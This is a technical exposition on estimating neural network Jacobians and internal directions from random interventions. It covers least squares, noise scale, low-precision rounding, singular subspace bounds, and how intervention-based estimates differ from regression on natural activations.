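Least squares reaches 10% error after about 4,600 draws. It is less accurate than the cross-moment estimator only when N is below d + 1 + rd. In that range both estimators have a relative squared error above 1, so a matrix of zeros, whose error is exactly 1, is more accurate than either. Least squares is therefore the better default under these assumptions, though the cross-moment formula is useful for proofs and when inverting a d-by-d matrix is impractical.

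### When the residual is nonlinearity

The assumption that residuals are independent of the injected noise rarely holds inside a network. With the input fixed, the output depends only on h, apart from rounding and any deliberate randomness in the model. The residual is then whatever part of the response the linear map misses,

R(ε) = F(h + σε) − F(h) − σJ_σε,

and ε determines it completely. It is uncorrelated with ε, because J_σ is the best linear predictor, but its typical size can depend strongly on ε.

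For F(h) = h³ at h = 0, the residual is σ³(ε³ − 3ε), with variance 6σ⁶. When N is large, the standard formula gives a variance of 6σ⁴/N for the estimated slope, but the true value is 42σ⁴/N. The formula gives too small a variance because the draws farthest from zero have both the most influence on the fitted slope and the largest residuals. Error bars calculated from it would be 2.6 times too narrow.

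Mourtada distinguishes the well-specified case, in which the average response is linear, from the misspecified case, in which it is not. His upper bounds show that the error still scales as d/N in the misspecified case when N is much larger than d. But these bounds require the residual's mean square to stay below the same fixed limit at every possible input, and the cubic example does not meet this condition.

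Two precautions take little extra computation. The first is to fit an intercept, which absorbs the average effect of curvature. For F(h) = ½‖h‖² at h = 0, an intercept reduces the mean squared residual by a factor of (d + 2)/2, or 385 when d = 768. Antithetic pairs remove this residual entirely. The second is to split the draws into two halves and estimate the matrix from each. Half the Frobenius distance between the two estimates directly measures the sampling error in their average, assuming only that the residuals have finite variance. It does not measure the gap between J_σ and J, because both halves share that gap.

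### A bound that covers every direction

Even when the error averages 10% over the whole matrix, it can be larger for particular combinations of outputs. Random matrix theory bounds this worst-case error. The N noise vectors form the rows of a matrix E, so that S = EᵀE/N. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) shows that, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²/2), every singular value of such a Gaussian matrix lies between √N − √d − t and √N + √d + t.

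Dividing by √N and squaring turns these into limits on the eigenvalues of S. With δ = (√d + t)/√N and δ below 1, the eigenvalues lie between (1 − δ)² and (1 + δ)². The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, and for S − I this gives

‖S − I‖ ≤ 2δ + δ².

For 768 entries, 76,900 draws and t = 3, δ is (27.7 + 3)/277.3 ≈ 0.11 and the bound is about 0.23, which holds with probability at least 97.8%. When the bound holds and F is linear, the cross-moment estimate predicts the response to any displacement of length 1 with an error of at most 23% of ‖J‖, the size of the largest response J gives to such a displacement. Lowering the bound to 10% takes about 396,000 draws.

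The cross-moment estimate is typically off by 10% for one output chosen in advance. The 23% bound covers all combinations of outputs. It matters when a researcher searches them for the most striking one, which may be the one that the random draws distorted most. The bound is relative to the largest response of J, so an error of that size could completely hide the response to a weak direction.

Least squares avoids the error J(S − I), but the eigenvalues of S still affect its estimate because the formula divides by them. With twice as many draws as dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue is around 0.09, so residual variance in the corresponding direction is about 12 times what it would be if S equalled the identity. With ten times as many draws as dimensions, the factor is about 2.

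### Rare, large responses

The singular-value bound covers only the injected noise, whose distribution the researcher controls, but the estimate also depends on the outputs. Even for linear F, each term Δε is the product of two Gaussian quantities, so extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. They are more common still when the response is cubic, and if F has steep jumps, a single large change can outweigh a long run of small ones. A bound on the estimate's error therefore needs a further assumption about how often large responses occur.

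*A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* uses Chebyshev's inequality for Gaussian draws because they have no maximum length. The number of draws this guarantee requires grows in inverse proportion to the permitted failure probability. Directions drawn uniformly from a sphere have a fixed length, which allows a sharper inequality, and the required number then grows only logarithmically as that probability falls. Reducing the failure probability from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the required number by 50 for Gaussian draws and by about 1.4 for spherical ones. These factors come from the proofs, and the practical gap is probably much smaller. For linear F, noise vectors of fixed length √d lower the cross-moment error only from (d + 1)/N to (d − 1)/N. With spherical noise, the estimate also converges to a different limit, the gradient of a function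 averaged over a ball.

Mourtada warns that least squares may perform poorly with heavy-tailed residuals and that robust estimators may be necessary. A common robust method is the median of means, which divides the draws into groups, computes an estimate from each group, and takes the median of each entry across groups. A few extreme runs can then distort only a few of the group estimates.

Robust averaging can also discard a real effect. Suppose an output stays at 0 in 99% of runs and jumps to 1 in the other 1%. If the runs are split into groups of 50, about 60% of the groups contain no jump, so the median of the estimates from many groups is zero, even though J_σ may be large. Before suppressing extreme runs, a researcher should check whether they come from numerical failure or from the network's actual response.

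### Choosing the noise scale

If J_σ at a particular σ is the quantity of interest, the question fixes σ. A researcher who wants J itself has to balance two errors. The bias described earlier is proportional to σ² for smooth F, so its square grows as σ⁴. Measurement noise of fixed variance contributes an error that shrinks as σ grows, because stronger perturbations produce larger signals. For constants A and B, the expected squared error is

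Aσ⁴ + B/(σ²N).

Setting the derivative to zero gives σ⁶ = B/(2AN). The best noise scale is therefore proportional to N^(−1/6). At that scale, the squared error is proportional to N^(−2/3) and the variance is twice the squared bias.

*Minimax Efficient Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators Using Black-Box Function Evaluations* (Lam, Li and Zhang, 2020) proves that this rate is the best possible in one dimension among estimators that are weighted sums of the measurements. The proof assumes that the function's third-order remainder is bounded by a constant a and that the noise in each measurement has variance at most b. Symmetric differences with step (18b/(a²n))^(1/6), where n is the number of runs, then achieve the smallest possible worst-case error. With a = 1, a noise standard deviation of 0.001 and 1,000 runs, the best step is about 0.05 and the root-mean-square error in the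 slope is at most about 0.0008.

At these rates, a thousand times as many runs, with a step about 3.2 times smaller, should reduce the root-mean-square error by only a factor of 10. Ordinary averaging at a fixed step would reduce random error by a factor of 32 but would not reduce the bias. One-sided differences do worse, with squared error falling only as n^(−1/2). Lam and colleagues also note that being able to choose where to measure helps. When the input points are given in advance, as in ordinary regression, the best rate for derivative estimation is known to be n^(−4/7).

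A network that returns the same output for the same state has no such measurement noise, so its residuals come from curvature and shrink along with σ. If F is smooth, reducing σ therefore improves the least-squares estimate of J until rounding errors dominate. The cross-moment estimator gains less, because its (d + 1)/N error remains however small σ is.

### The floor from low-precision arithmetic

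Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with 8 significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so if a token's score is 20, rounding erases any change smaller than about 0.06. Rounding can also erase the noise added to h. An entry of h between 1 and 2 can change only in steps of about 0.008, so noise with σ = 0.001 usually leaves it unchanged.

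*A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison* treats such errors as a bounded disturbance of size at most ε_f. For symmetric differences along the coordinates, with a single output whose second derivatives are M-Lipschitz, the error is at most

√d · (Mσ²/6 + ε_f/σ).

The best step is (3ε_f/M)^(1/3), which gives a bound of about 1.04 · √d · (Mε_f²)^(1/3). The bound does not depend on the number of repetitions. Repeating a coordinate difference on a deterministic machine returns the same rounded number each time, so averaging cannot remove the error.

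Rounding affects random perturbations less, because each draw puts the output at a different point between two rounded values. Rounding turns a smooth response into a staircase, and the injected noise smooths it again. If a linear output changes with standard deviation s and the rounding step is q, the estimated slope converges to a value that differs from the true slope by a proportion of at most about 2exp(−2π²s²/q²). This bound is 1.4% when s is half the rounding step and 58% when s is a quarter of it. For much smaller noise, the estimate is either zero or, if the output is close to a point where the rounded value changes, far too large.

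This gives a rough lower limit for σ. For a score near 20 in bfloat16, s should be at least about 0.06. If the corresponding row of J has length 2, then s = 2σ, so σ should be at least about 0.03. Rounding inside the downstream layers adds further error. The injected state is also rounded, so a researcher can record its actual displacement and regress on that instead of on σε. Running the downstream computation in 32-bit arithmetic lowers this limit by a factor of tens of thousands but takes more compute.

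### Random directions or one coordinate at a time

The classical alternative to random noise is to perturb each of the d coordinates separately. With one-sided differences, this recovers a noiseless linear map exactly from d perturbed runs and one baseline run. Least squares also recovers the map exactly from d Gaussian draws.

*A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison* concludes that random directions have no theoretical or practical advantage in standard gradient-free optimisation. Coordinate differences, linear interpolation and averages over random directions all need a number of samples proportional to d, but the constants are larger for the averages. In noiseless tests on a curved function, smaller steps steadily improved the accuracy of the first two methods but not of the averages. *Finite Difference Gradient Approximation* also argues that the benefit of randomisation inside an optimisation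 method is unclear, and cites evidence for the opposite.

Lam and colleagues' result for noisy measurements is less favorable to random perturbations. The worst-case squared error of symmetric coordinate differences is within a factor of d^(1/3) of the lowest achievable by any weighted sum of the measurements. The worst-case error of averaged random perturbations is unbounded unless the size of the gradient is limited. This is because the error in the (d + 1)/N formula is proportional to ‖J‖_F², which grows without bound as the function gets steeper.

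These criticisms apply mainly to the cross-moment method of combining measurements. Least squares sets its weights to recover any linear function exactly, and it can do so even with random directions. Linear interpolation, which performs well in the noiseless tests, is least squares with exactly d directions.

When measurements are noisy, the advantage of Gaussian draws over coordinate probes depends on what limits the size of a perturbation. If each coordinate may move by about σ, a Gaussian draw moves all d coordinates at once, while a coordinate probe moves only one. For large N, the expected squared error per output is then about dτ²/(σ²N) with Gaussian draws and least squares, a factor of d smaller than the d²τ²/(σ²N) with coordinate probes. If the limit is instead on the total length of the displacement, coordinate steps can have length σ√d and the advantage vanishes. For σ = 0.1 and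 d = 768, such a step moves a single coordinate by about 2.8, which may be far outside its normal range.

Random orthogonal directions combine the strengths of both designs. With d such directions of length √d, S equals the identity exactly, so the cross-moment and least-squares estimates coincide and recover a linear map without error. Researchers can produce these directions by orthogonalising Gaussian vectors. When d is a power of two, such as 4,096, they can also use the rows of a suitable matrix with entries of ±1, which fast algorithms can multiply by.

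Choosing coordinates at random is inefficient because some come up repeatedly before others come up at all. Covering all 768 takes about 5,500 draws on average, whereas working through them in order takes 768.

When F is nonlinear, a researcher who wants J_σ also has a reason unrelated to efficiency to use Gaussian noise, because coordinate differences change only one coordinate at a time.

### Fewer draws for sparse maps

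The count of 76,900 draws is for estimating the whole matrix, most of whose entries may be small. Finding one dominant effect takes far fewer. For a linear output with gradient a, the cross-moment estimate of entry j has variance (‖a‖² + a_j²)/N. If one entry equals half of ‖a‖, 500 draws are enough to estimate it to within about 10%. The errors in the other 767 entries will usually stay below about 0.15‖a‖, so the dominant entry is easy to identify.

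Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, extends this idea to a whole row. If at most s of the row's d entries are nonzero, on the order of s·log(d/s) Gaussian measurements are enough to recover it. The usual method is to find all rows that fit the measurements and choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

The logarithm comes from applying the singular-value bound to many selections of columns at once. If two different rows each have s non-zero entries, they differ in at most 2s places. The rows can be distinguished from the measurements if every selection of k = 2s columns of the noise matrix E is well conditioned, meaning that its singular values are all close to √N. For one selection, the bound applies with k in place of d. There are at most (ed/k)^k selections (e is the base of natural logarithms), so the failure probability for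 each one, 2exp(−t²/2), has to be small enough that the sum over all selections is also small. That requires t² to be somewhat above 2k·log(ed/k), and N has to be a sufficiently large multiple of k + t². The required number of draws is therefore proportional to s·log(d/s), while least squares without the sparsity assumption needs at least d draws.

For d = 768 and s = 10, s·log(d/s) is about 43. The number of interventions needed is a multiple of this that depends on the algorithm and the residuals, but it can still be well below 768. With s = 200 the expression is about 270, so a multiple of three would exceed 768. All m outputs can use the same runs, even if each depends on a different set of coordinates.

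Sparse recovery reduces the number of interventions needed only if the map is sparse in a basis that the researcher can specify. A direction that the network uses may be spread over all of the state's coordinates, which makes every entry of the row non-zero. Because isotropic Gaussian noise has the same distribution after any rotation, a researcher can collect the runs first and then try several orthonormal bases on the same data, holding out some runs to test the fitted map. Entries smaller than the error from nonlinear residuals cannot be distinguished from zero. Whether trained networks have maps sparse enough to benefit is an empirical question, and researchers have tested sparse recovery on GPT-2.

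## When the estimated directions can be trusted

Researchers often want only the few internal directions that move the output most, which they get by decomposing the estimated matrix. The size of the matrix's error poorly predicts the error in these directions. With 768 draws in 768 dimensions, the cross-moment estimate of a gradient has an error as large as the gradient, but points within about 45° of the true gradient. In the three-dimensional example below, a 5% error in the matrix turns the leading direction by 40°.

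### Singular values and singular vectors

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

J = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here v₁, v₂, … are orthogonal unit vectors in the space of internal states, and u₁, u₂, … are orthogonal unit vectors in the space of outputs. The singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 give the strength of each piece, and the rank of J is the number of singular values that are nonzero. Moving the state by one unit along v₁ changes the output by s₁ along u₁, and no displacement of length 1 has a larger effect. Among the directions orthogonal to v₁, v₂ has the largest effect, and so on.

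With a single output, the singular value decomposition of J has only one term. For J = (2, −1), s₁ is √5 ≈ 2.24 and v₁ is (0.89, −0.45), which is the gradient rescaled to length 1. With several outputs, the v's are the eigenvectors of the symmetric matrix JᵀJ, with eigenvalues s₁², s₂², ….

"Largest effect" means largest effect per unit of length, so rescaling the coordinates can change how the directions rank. Real inputs may also never move the state along v₁.

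### Three bounds on the damage

Let hats mark estimated quantities and let ‖Ĵ − J‖ be the operator norm of the estimation error, as in the singular-value bound of the previous section. Weyl's inequality limits the error in every singular value:

|ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ‖Ĵ − J‖.

If an estimated singular value is larger than ‖Ĵ − J‖, the corresponding true value therefore cannot be zero. Researchers don't know ‖Ĵ − J‖, but they can estimate the part due to sampling error by running the earlier split-half check with the operator norm instead of the Frobenius norm.

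To compare directions, *Analysis of Singular Subspaces Under Random Perturbations* (Wang, 2024) uses the principal angles between two subspaces of the same dimension. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, but only over vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. The largest principal angle, θ, is 0° when the subspaces coincide and 90° when one contains a direction perpendicular to the whole of the other.

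The Davis–Kahan theorem bounds θ for the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix, such as JᵀJ. The classical version involves eigenvalues of both the true and the estimated matrix. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, replaced this with a condition on the true eigenvalues alone. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses their variant in this form, for the subspace of the top k eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix A with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …:

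sin θ ≤ 2‖Â − A‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁).

The formula also holds with the true and estimated matrices swapped, so a researcher can use the estimated matrix's gap in the denominator instead.

Wedin's theorem extends the result to singular vectors of rectangular matrices. In a slightly weakened form, for the top k input directions or the top k output directions, it states

sin θ ≤ ‖Ĵ − J‖ / (sₖ − ŝₖ₊₁),

provided that the denominator is positive. By Weyl's inequality, ŝₖ₊₁ exceeds sₖ₊₁ by at most ‖Ĵ − J‖, and it follows that sin θ ≤ 2‖Ĵ − J‖ / (sₖ − sₖ₊₁). The error in a set of directions is thus at most twice the error in the matrix divided by the spectral gap below that set. If the directions of J itself are the target, ‖Ĵ − J‖ also includes the difference between J_σ and J.

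### An unstable direction in a stable plane

Suppose J is a 3-by-3 diagonal matrix with entries 2, 1.98 and 0.1, and the estimate has an error of 0.05 in every off-diagonal entry. The operator norm of this error is 0.1, or 5% of ‖J‖.

The true leading direction is the first coordinate axis. The estimated one lies about 40° away, because the error of 0.05 that mixes the first two axes is larger than the 0.02 difference between their singular values. The plane spanned by the first two estimated directions is tilted only 2° from the true plane. Wedin's theorem predicts this pattern, because its bound tightens as the gap to the next singular value grows. The gap below the first direction is 0.02, so the theorem bounds the sine of the angle by 10, which is useless because a sine never exceeds 1, while the gap of 1.88 below the pair limits the tilt of the plane to about 6°.

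If the two leading singular values were equal, v₁ would not be uniquely defined even without error, because rotating v₁ and v₂ within their plane, and applying the same rotation to u₁ and u₂, would give an equally valid decomposition. *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) mentions that this is why the original Davis–Kahan theorem concerns the subspace the eigenvectors span together.

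It is therefore safer to cut the list of directions at a large gap and report the subspace above it. Another reason to report a subspace is that language models can represent a concept in more than one dimension. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, find that the months of the year lie on a ring in Mistral-7B, and that moving the state around this ring changes the model's calendar predictions. A ring needs at least two dimensions. If the two directions of its plane affect the output about equally, the choice of v₁ within the plane has no meaning even when the estimate is exact.

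Wedin's bound covers the worst possible error, and random errors usually do less harm. For a low-rank matrix with independent Gaussian errors in its entries, Wang proves a bound that divides most of the error by the singular value sₖ, which may be large, and only a small part by the gap. This would help when two strong directions have similar strength. However, the constants are very large. For a 768-by-768 matrix, the explicit version of the theorem applies only when the gap is more than 100 times the typical operator norm of the error, and Wedin's bound already guarantees an angle of about 1° or less at that size. Wang did not try to optimise the constants, so the result is more useful for showing how accuracy scales than for computing error bars.

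### One output in 768 dimensions

When F is linear and has a single output, J is a row vector g, the gradient of F. The natural measure of accuracy is the cosine of the angle between g and its estimate. A cosine of 1 means that the two point in the same direction. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value.

Of the cross-moment estimate's relative squared error of (d + 1)/N, nearly all, (d − 1)/N, lies at right angles to g. The cosine is therefore close to

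1/√(1 + d/N).

When N is below d, least squares has infinitely many exact solutions, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest norm. For a linear F without residuals, this solution is the projection of g onto the span of the N noise vectors. That span is a random N-dimensional subspace, so the projection has on average a fraction N/d of the squared length of g, and its cosine with g is about √(N/d).

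The last column of the table adds residuals that are independent of the noise and have 5% of the variance of the linear response.

| Draws | Cross-moment | Least squares | Least squares with residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 384 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 760 | 0.70 | 0.99 | about 0.4 |
| 768 | 0.71 | 1.00 | about 0.1 |
| 1,536 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 7,680 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

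With residuals, increasing the number of draws from 384 to 768 makes the least-squares direction much worse, because the error of least squares rises sharply near N = d. The researcher can limit this error by adding a small squared penalty on the coefficients, or avoid it by keeping N well away from d. The cross-moment estimate requires no matrix inversion and gets worse only gradually as the number of draws falls.

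A researcher can approximate an estimate's cosine with g, without knowing g, by comparing estimates from two independent halves of the data. The errors in the two estimates are nearly orthogonal, so the cosine between the estimates is about the square of each one's cosine with g. If the estimates from two halves of 768 draws each have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.71 with g, and the cross-moment estimate from all 1,536 draws has a cosine of about 0.82 with g.

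The single-output case also shows that input and output directions can differ greatly in accuracy. After 768 draws, the cross-moment estimate of the input direction is still 45° off, while the output direction is just a sign, plus or minus, and is almost certainly right. *Graph Topic Modeling for Documents with Spatial or Covariate Dependencies* (2024) notes that Wedin's original bound treats input and output directions symmetrically. *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) proves a separate bound for each.

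### Why forward runs find output directions first

For a linear map of rank r, the response to each random intervention is a combination of the r output directions u₁, …, uᵣ. After r interventions, the responses span all r directions with probability 1, and further interventions don't enlarge the span. Recovering the input directions takes many more interventions. *Operator learning without the adjoint* (Boullé, Halikias and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a rank-one matrix J = uvᵀ, whose response to an intervention x is (v·x)u. One intervention reveals the direction of u but only a single number about v, so determining all of v takes as many interventions as the state has dimensions.

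A vector-Jacobian product removes the difficulty, since uᵀJ is a multiple of vᵀ. Randomised singular value decomposition, a standard algorithm for low-rank approximation, uses both kinds of product:

1. Probe J with slightly more random vectors than the rank sought, and collect the responses.
2. Turn the responses into a set of perpendicular output directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix Q.
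3. Compute QᵀJ with one backward pass per column of Q.
4. Decompose QQᵀJ, which approximates J.

If J has rank 10 exactly, 10 forward probes and 10 backward passes recover it, whereas forward probes alone would need 768 in a state of that size. (The probes must be small, or else the backward passes must also run at noisy states. Otherwise steps 1 and 3 measure two different matrices, J_σ and J.)

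Halikias, Hochstenbach and Townsend (2026), in *Transpose-free linear algebra*, study what an algorithm can learn from forward products alone. They note that a difference quotient approximates the Jacobian's action on a vector, but that no similar expression exists for its transpose. Someone who can only run a network forwards therefore has only forward products to work with. They show that all matrices consistent with a set of responses act identically on the span of the probes, but that the responses don't constrain how they act on displacements perpendicular to that span. Minimum-norm least squares sets this unknown part to zero, so a zero effect in the estimate may mean only that no probe had a component in that direction.

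Their main theorem on approximation covers randomized algorithms that choose each probe based on earlier responses. Such an algorithm needs at least n forward products if, for every matrix with n columns and at most n rows, it returns with probability at least 2/3 a matrix of rank at most k whose Frobenius error is within a fixed factor of the best possible. The proof considers matrices with a single non-zero row, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, which amounts to the single-output network above. The best possible error for such a matrix is zero, so the algorithm must recover the row exactly. With fewer than n probes, at least one component of the row is completely unknown.

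The theorem concerns exact recovery, which interpretability rarely needs, but approximate recovery also takes many forward runs. If g is a random Gaussian vector, the part of g outside the span of the probes is equally likely to point either way, so the best estimate is the part inside the span. The minimum-norm solution gives this estimate and reaches a typical cosine of √(N/d), which no choice of probes can exceed. In 768 dimensions, reaching a cosine of 0.95 takes about 690 forward runs or one backward pass.

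The squared length of Jε averages to ‖J‖_F², with a relative standard error of at most √(2/N), so 200 runs are enough to measure the total strength of a linear map to within about 10%, whatever the dimension. Halikias and colleagues prove that for any fixed set of fewer than n probes, some matrix has an arbitrarily large effect outside their span, which the probes miss. Random noise is unlikely to miss a strong effect, because it has a component along every direction. A strong effect will therefore show up in the outputs after far fewer runs than it takes to identify which displacement causes it.

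Structure known in advance can replace the backward pass. Boullé and colleagues give the example of a Toeplitz matrix, which two forward probes determine at any size because its entries are constant along each diagonal. They also consider low-rank matrices whose input and output subspaces nearly coincide. When the true matrix is symmetric but is known to be so only to within some tolerance, the remaining uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the tolerance, so halving the uncertainty requires a tolerance four times smaller. We have no general reason to expect the map from one layer of a network to a later one to be nearly symmetric.

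In an experiment by Boullé and colleagues, a neural network learned the response function of a convection–diffusion equation from 25 input–output pairs sampled on a 200-point grid, with an error of 0.3–0.5%. The error grew roughly in proportion to the equation's asymmetry. They credit such successes to the smoothness of the operators in physical systems. Sparsity can similarly help when estimating network maps.

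### Span recovery in ReLU networks

A single output has only one gradient at each state, but the gradient differs between states where different rectified units are on. *Span Recovery for Deep Neural Networks with Applications to Input Obfuscation* (Jayaram, Woodruff and Zhang, 2020) uses this variation to find the full span of input directions that a network's output depends on. The networks have the form M(x) = f(Ax), where A is a k-by-n matrix of rank k with k smaller than n, so every gradient of M is a linear combination of the rows of A, whatever f is. The method draws random Gaussian inputs, finds the gradient at each one from function values, and returns the span of these gradients.

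For fully connected networks of rectified units with one output, Jayaram and colleagues prove a guarantee under these assumptions, with γ a positive constant:

- For a Gaussian input, each of the 2ᵏ on–off patterns of the first layer's units has probability at least γ/2ᵏ.
- Multiplying the later weight matrices together, after switching off any units that leave at least one on in each of those layers, gives a vector with no zero entries.
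- The output of the network is zero with probability at most γ/8.

The method then makes on the order of kn·log(k/δ)/γ queries, all of which it can choose in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a subspace of dimension at least k/2 that lies inside the row span of A. The factor n appears because each gradient takes on the order of n forward runs, so the theorem is consistent with the lower bound above. The method gains information by moving to new inputs.

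Jayaram and colleagues verify the assumptions for suitable random weights but not for trained ones. A second theorem covers networks that have twice-differentiable activation functions and a final threshold that turns the output into a yes or no. If the gradients near the threshold meet certain size conditions, an adaptive method approximately recovers all k dimensions, using a number of queries polynomial in the problem size.

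Jayaram and colleagues tried to recover the 80 dimensions that a network's first layer reads from 784 inputs. Fewer than 100 gradients recovered all 80 in a network with later layers of 40, 30, 20 and 10 units, both with random weights and after training on images of handwritten digits. The gradients often recovered only part of the span when the later layers had only a few units. The researchers then added large amounts of noise in the directions the first layer does not read, and the trained network still classified the resulting images, which looked like static, as digits with high confidence.

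This applies to an internal state only if everything downstream reads the state through a narrow matrix A. In a language model, many components usually read the same state, and together they may read every dimension of it. The gradients must also be precise. The experiments used automatic differentiation and counted a singular value as non-zero if it exceeded 0.00001 times the largest. If the gradients were instead estimated from random interventions with a 10% error, nearly every direction would pass that test, including the 704 that the network ignores.

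### Counting causal dimensions

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, propose a number for how many directions of a layer influence a language model's output. They average JᵀJ over inputs x:

Σ = E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)].

Unlike an average of J, this average does not let opposite effects on different inputs cancel. Dividing the eigenvalues of Σ by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂, …, and the causal dimensionality κ is the effective rank

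κ = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where the sum runs over the shares. If r eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, κ equals r. Unequal eigenvalues lower it.

Sarkar and Deka do not compute these eigenvalues. They call an exact calculation intractable because it would take d backward passes per input. It would actually take d forward-mode passes, since the model has far more outputs than state dimensions, but that is still a lot of computation. An unbiased estimate of JᵀJ can be made with fewer passes. For a random Gaussian combination w of the outputs, one backward pass gives Jᵀw, and the average of (Jᵀw)(Jᵀw)ᵀ over w is JᵀJ. Resolving the whole spectrum this way would still take many more than d passes.

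They estimated κ with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, where d is 2,304, they used dictionaries of seven sizes, from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features. They scored each feature by attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation of its effect on the output, and counted the features above a fixed threshold. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the number of features that ever became active grew 15.6-fold, while the number above the threshold grew only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427. A saturating curve fitted to the four largest dictionaries levels off at 1,990, which they report as their estimate of κ.

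That figure is very uncertain. One 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 4,225 and another from 545 to 5,130, and both extend past 2,304, the largest value κ can take. The participation ratio of the feature scores, a different measure of concentration, is about 280. Several features can share one direction, so the count is not a rank. The count reached 28,801 in a series of dictionaries where the number of active features was not fixed.

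Sarkar and Deka also report other checks that went badly. The slow growth failed their preregistered test of robustness to the threshold, and at a threshold ten times looser the count grew 21-fold, faster than the number of active features. In a toy model with 50 known causal directions, autoencoders recovered none of them in 24 runs. A model 3.5 times larger had the same count of 328 because they set each threshold to select the top 2% of features, though the score distributions also had similar shapes. The definition of κ is sound, but this evidence does not establish its value for Gemma.

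Random interventions could estimate Σ directly, and sampling noise would then push κ upwards. Suppose one output has exactly the same gradient g at every state, so that κ is 1. For a linear F, the cross-moment estimate ĝ (as a column) from N draws satisfies

E[ĝĝᵀ] = (1 + 1/N)·ggᵀ + (‖g‖²/N)·I.

The last term adds a small eigenvalue in every direction of the state. Averaging over more states does not remove it, because N counts the draws at each state. For d = 768 and a very large number of states, the formula gives:

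| Draws per state | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 505 | 68 |
| 768 | 55 | 4.0 |
| 7,680 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Exact gradient | 1 | 1 |

The participation ratio is (Σᵢλᵢ)²/Σᵢλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the averaged matrix. It is less affected because squaring gives small eigenvalues less relative weight. Least squares with 1,536 draws and the earlier 5% residuals would give an effective rank of about 1.7.

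A better remedy is to estimate the gradient twice at each state from separate draws and average the products ĝ₁ĝ₂ᵀ. The two errors are independent and average out, so for a linear F the expected product is exactly ggᵀ. Too few states make κ too low instead. With one output and 200 states, even exact gradients span at most 200 dimensions, so κ cannot exceed 200.

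## Why regression on natural activations can give a different map

A researcher can also estimate a linear map without intervening at all. Running the network on many prompts yields a natural state h and an output y for each one, and ordinary regression of y on h gives the matrix

W = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹.

Regression on natural activations takes one run per prompt, or none if the activations are already saved. It gives the same map as random Gaussian interventions when the output is a linear function of h plus a constant, and nothing else that varies with h affects the output. Otherwise, correlated activations and curvature can make the two estimates differ, sometimes enough to reverse the sign of an effect.

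### Correlated activations

The output of a language model depends on the states at several token positions. These states tend to be correlated because they come from the same text. Let h be one coordinate of the state at the chosen position, let z be a coordinate at another position, and let the output be y = 2z − h. Suppose that across prompts both coordinates are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. Raising h by 1 while z stays fixed lowers the output by 1, but the regression slope across prompts is

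Cov(2z − h, h) = 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

The slope is positive because prompts with a high h usually have a high z too. If the researcher instead adds σε to h, the output changes by −σε regardless of h and z, so regressing the changes on the noise gives a slope of −1.

The same reasoning works for a nonlinear network. Write the output as F(h, z), where z now holds every other state that varies between prompts. Within one prompt h and z are constants, so the estimate converges to the smoothed Jacobian there, J_σ(h, z). The random number generator draws ε from the same distribution for every prompt, so averaging over prompts gives the average of J_σ(h, z). The correlation between h and z does not enter, and neither does the shape of their distribution. (If σ varies from prompt to prompt, this average no longer weights prompts equally, because least squares gives more weight to those with stronger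 noise.)

Including z in the observational regression would also fix the linear example, giving slopes of −1 and 2. In a real network, the researcher would need to include every state that correlates with h and affects the output, and these states may have more coordinates than there are prompts. If z always equals h in natural text, regression can't separate their effects, however much text is used.

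Joshi and colleagues describe this difference using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which puts association on the first rung and intervention on the second. A probe, which is a model trained to predict a concept from internal states, can show that the concept is decodable from those states. On their account, this is evidence of association and is not enough to conclude that changing the state would change the output, which is a claim about intervention.

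### A curve sampled at two points

The two designs can disagree even when there is only one variable, and so no correlation between variables. Let h be −1 or 1 with equal probability and let F(h) = h³. The regression uses only the points (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so its slope is 1. The derivative 3h² equals 3 at both points. The randomised estimate converges to 3 + 3σ², which is 3.03 for σ = 0.1.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, use this cubic to separate a slope across prompts from an average of slopes within them. How much the two differ depends on the distribution of h. For any symmetric distribution with variance 1, the regression slope is E[h⁴] and the average derivative is 3:

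| Natural values of h | Regression slope | Average derivative | Randomised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | 1 | 3 | 3 + 3σ² |
| Standard normal | 3 | 3 | 3 + 3σ² |
| 0 in 99% of prompts, otherwise −10 or 10 | 100 | 3 | 3 + 3σ² |

For the normal distribution, the regression slope matches the average derivative because Stein's identity applies to h itself. In the last row, the slope depends almost entirely on rare large values.

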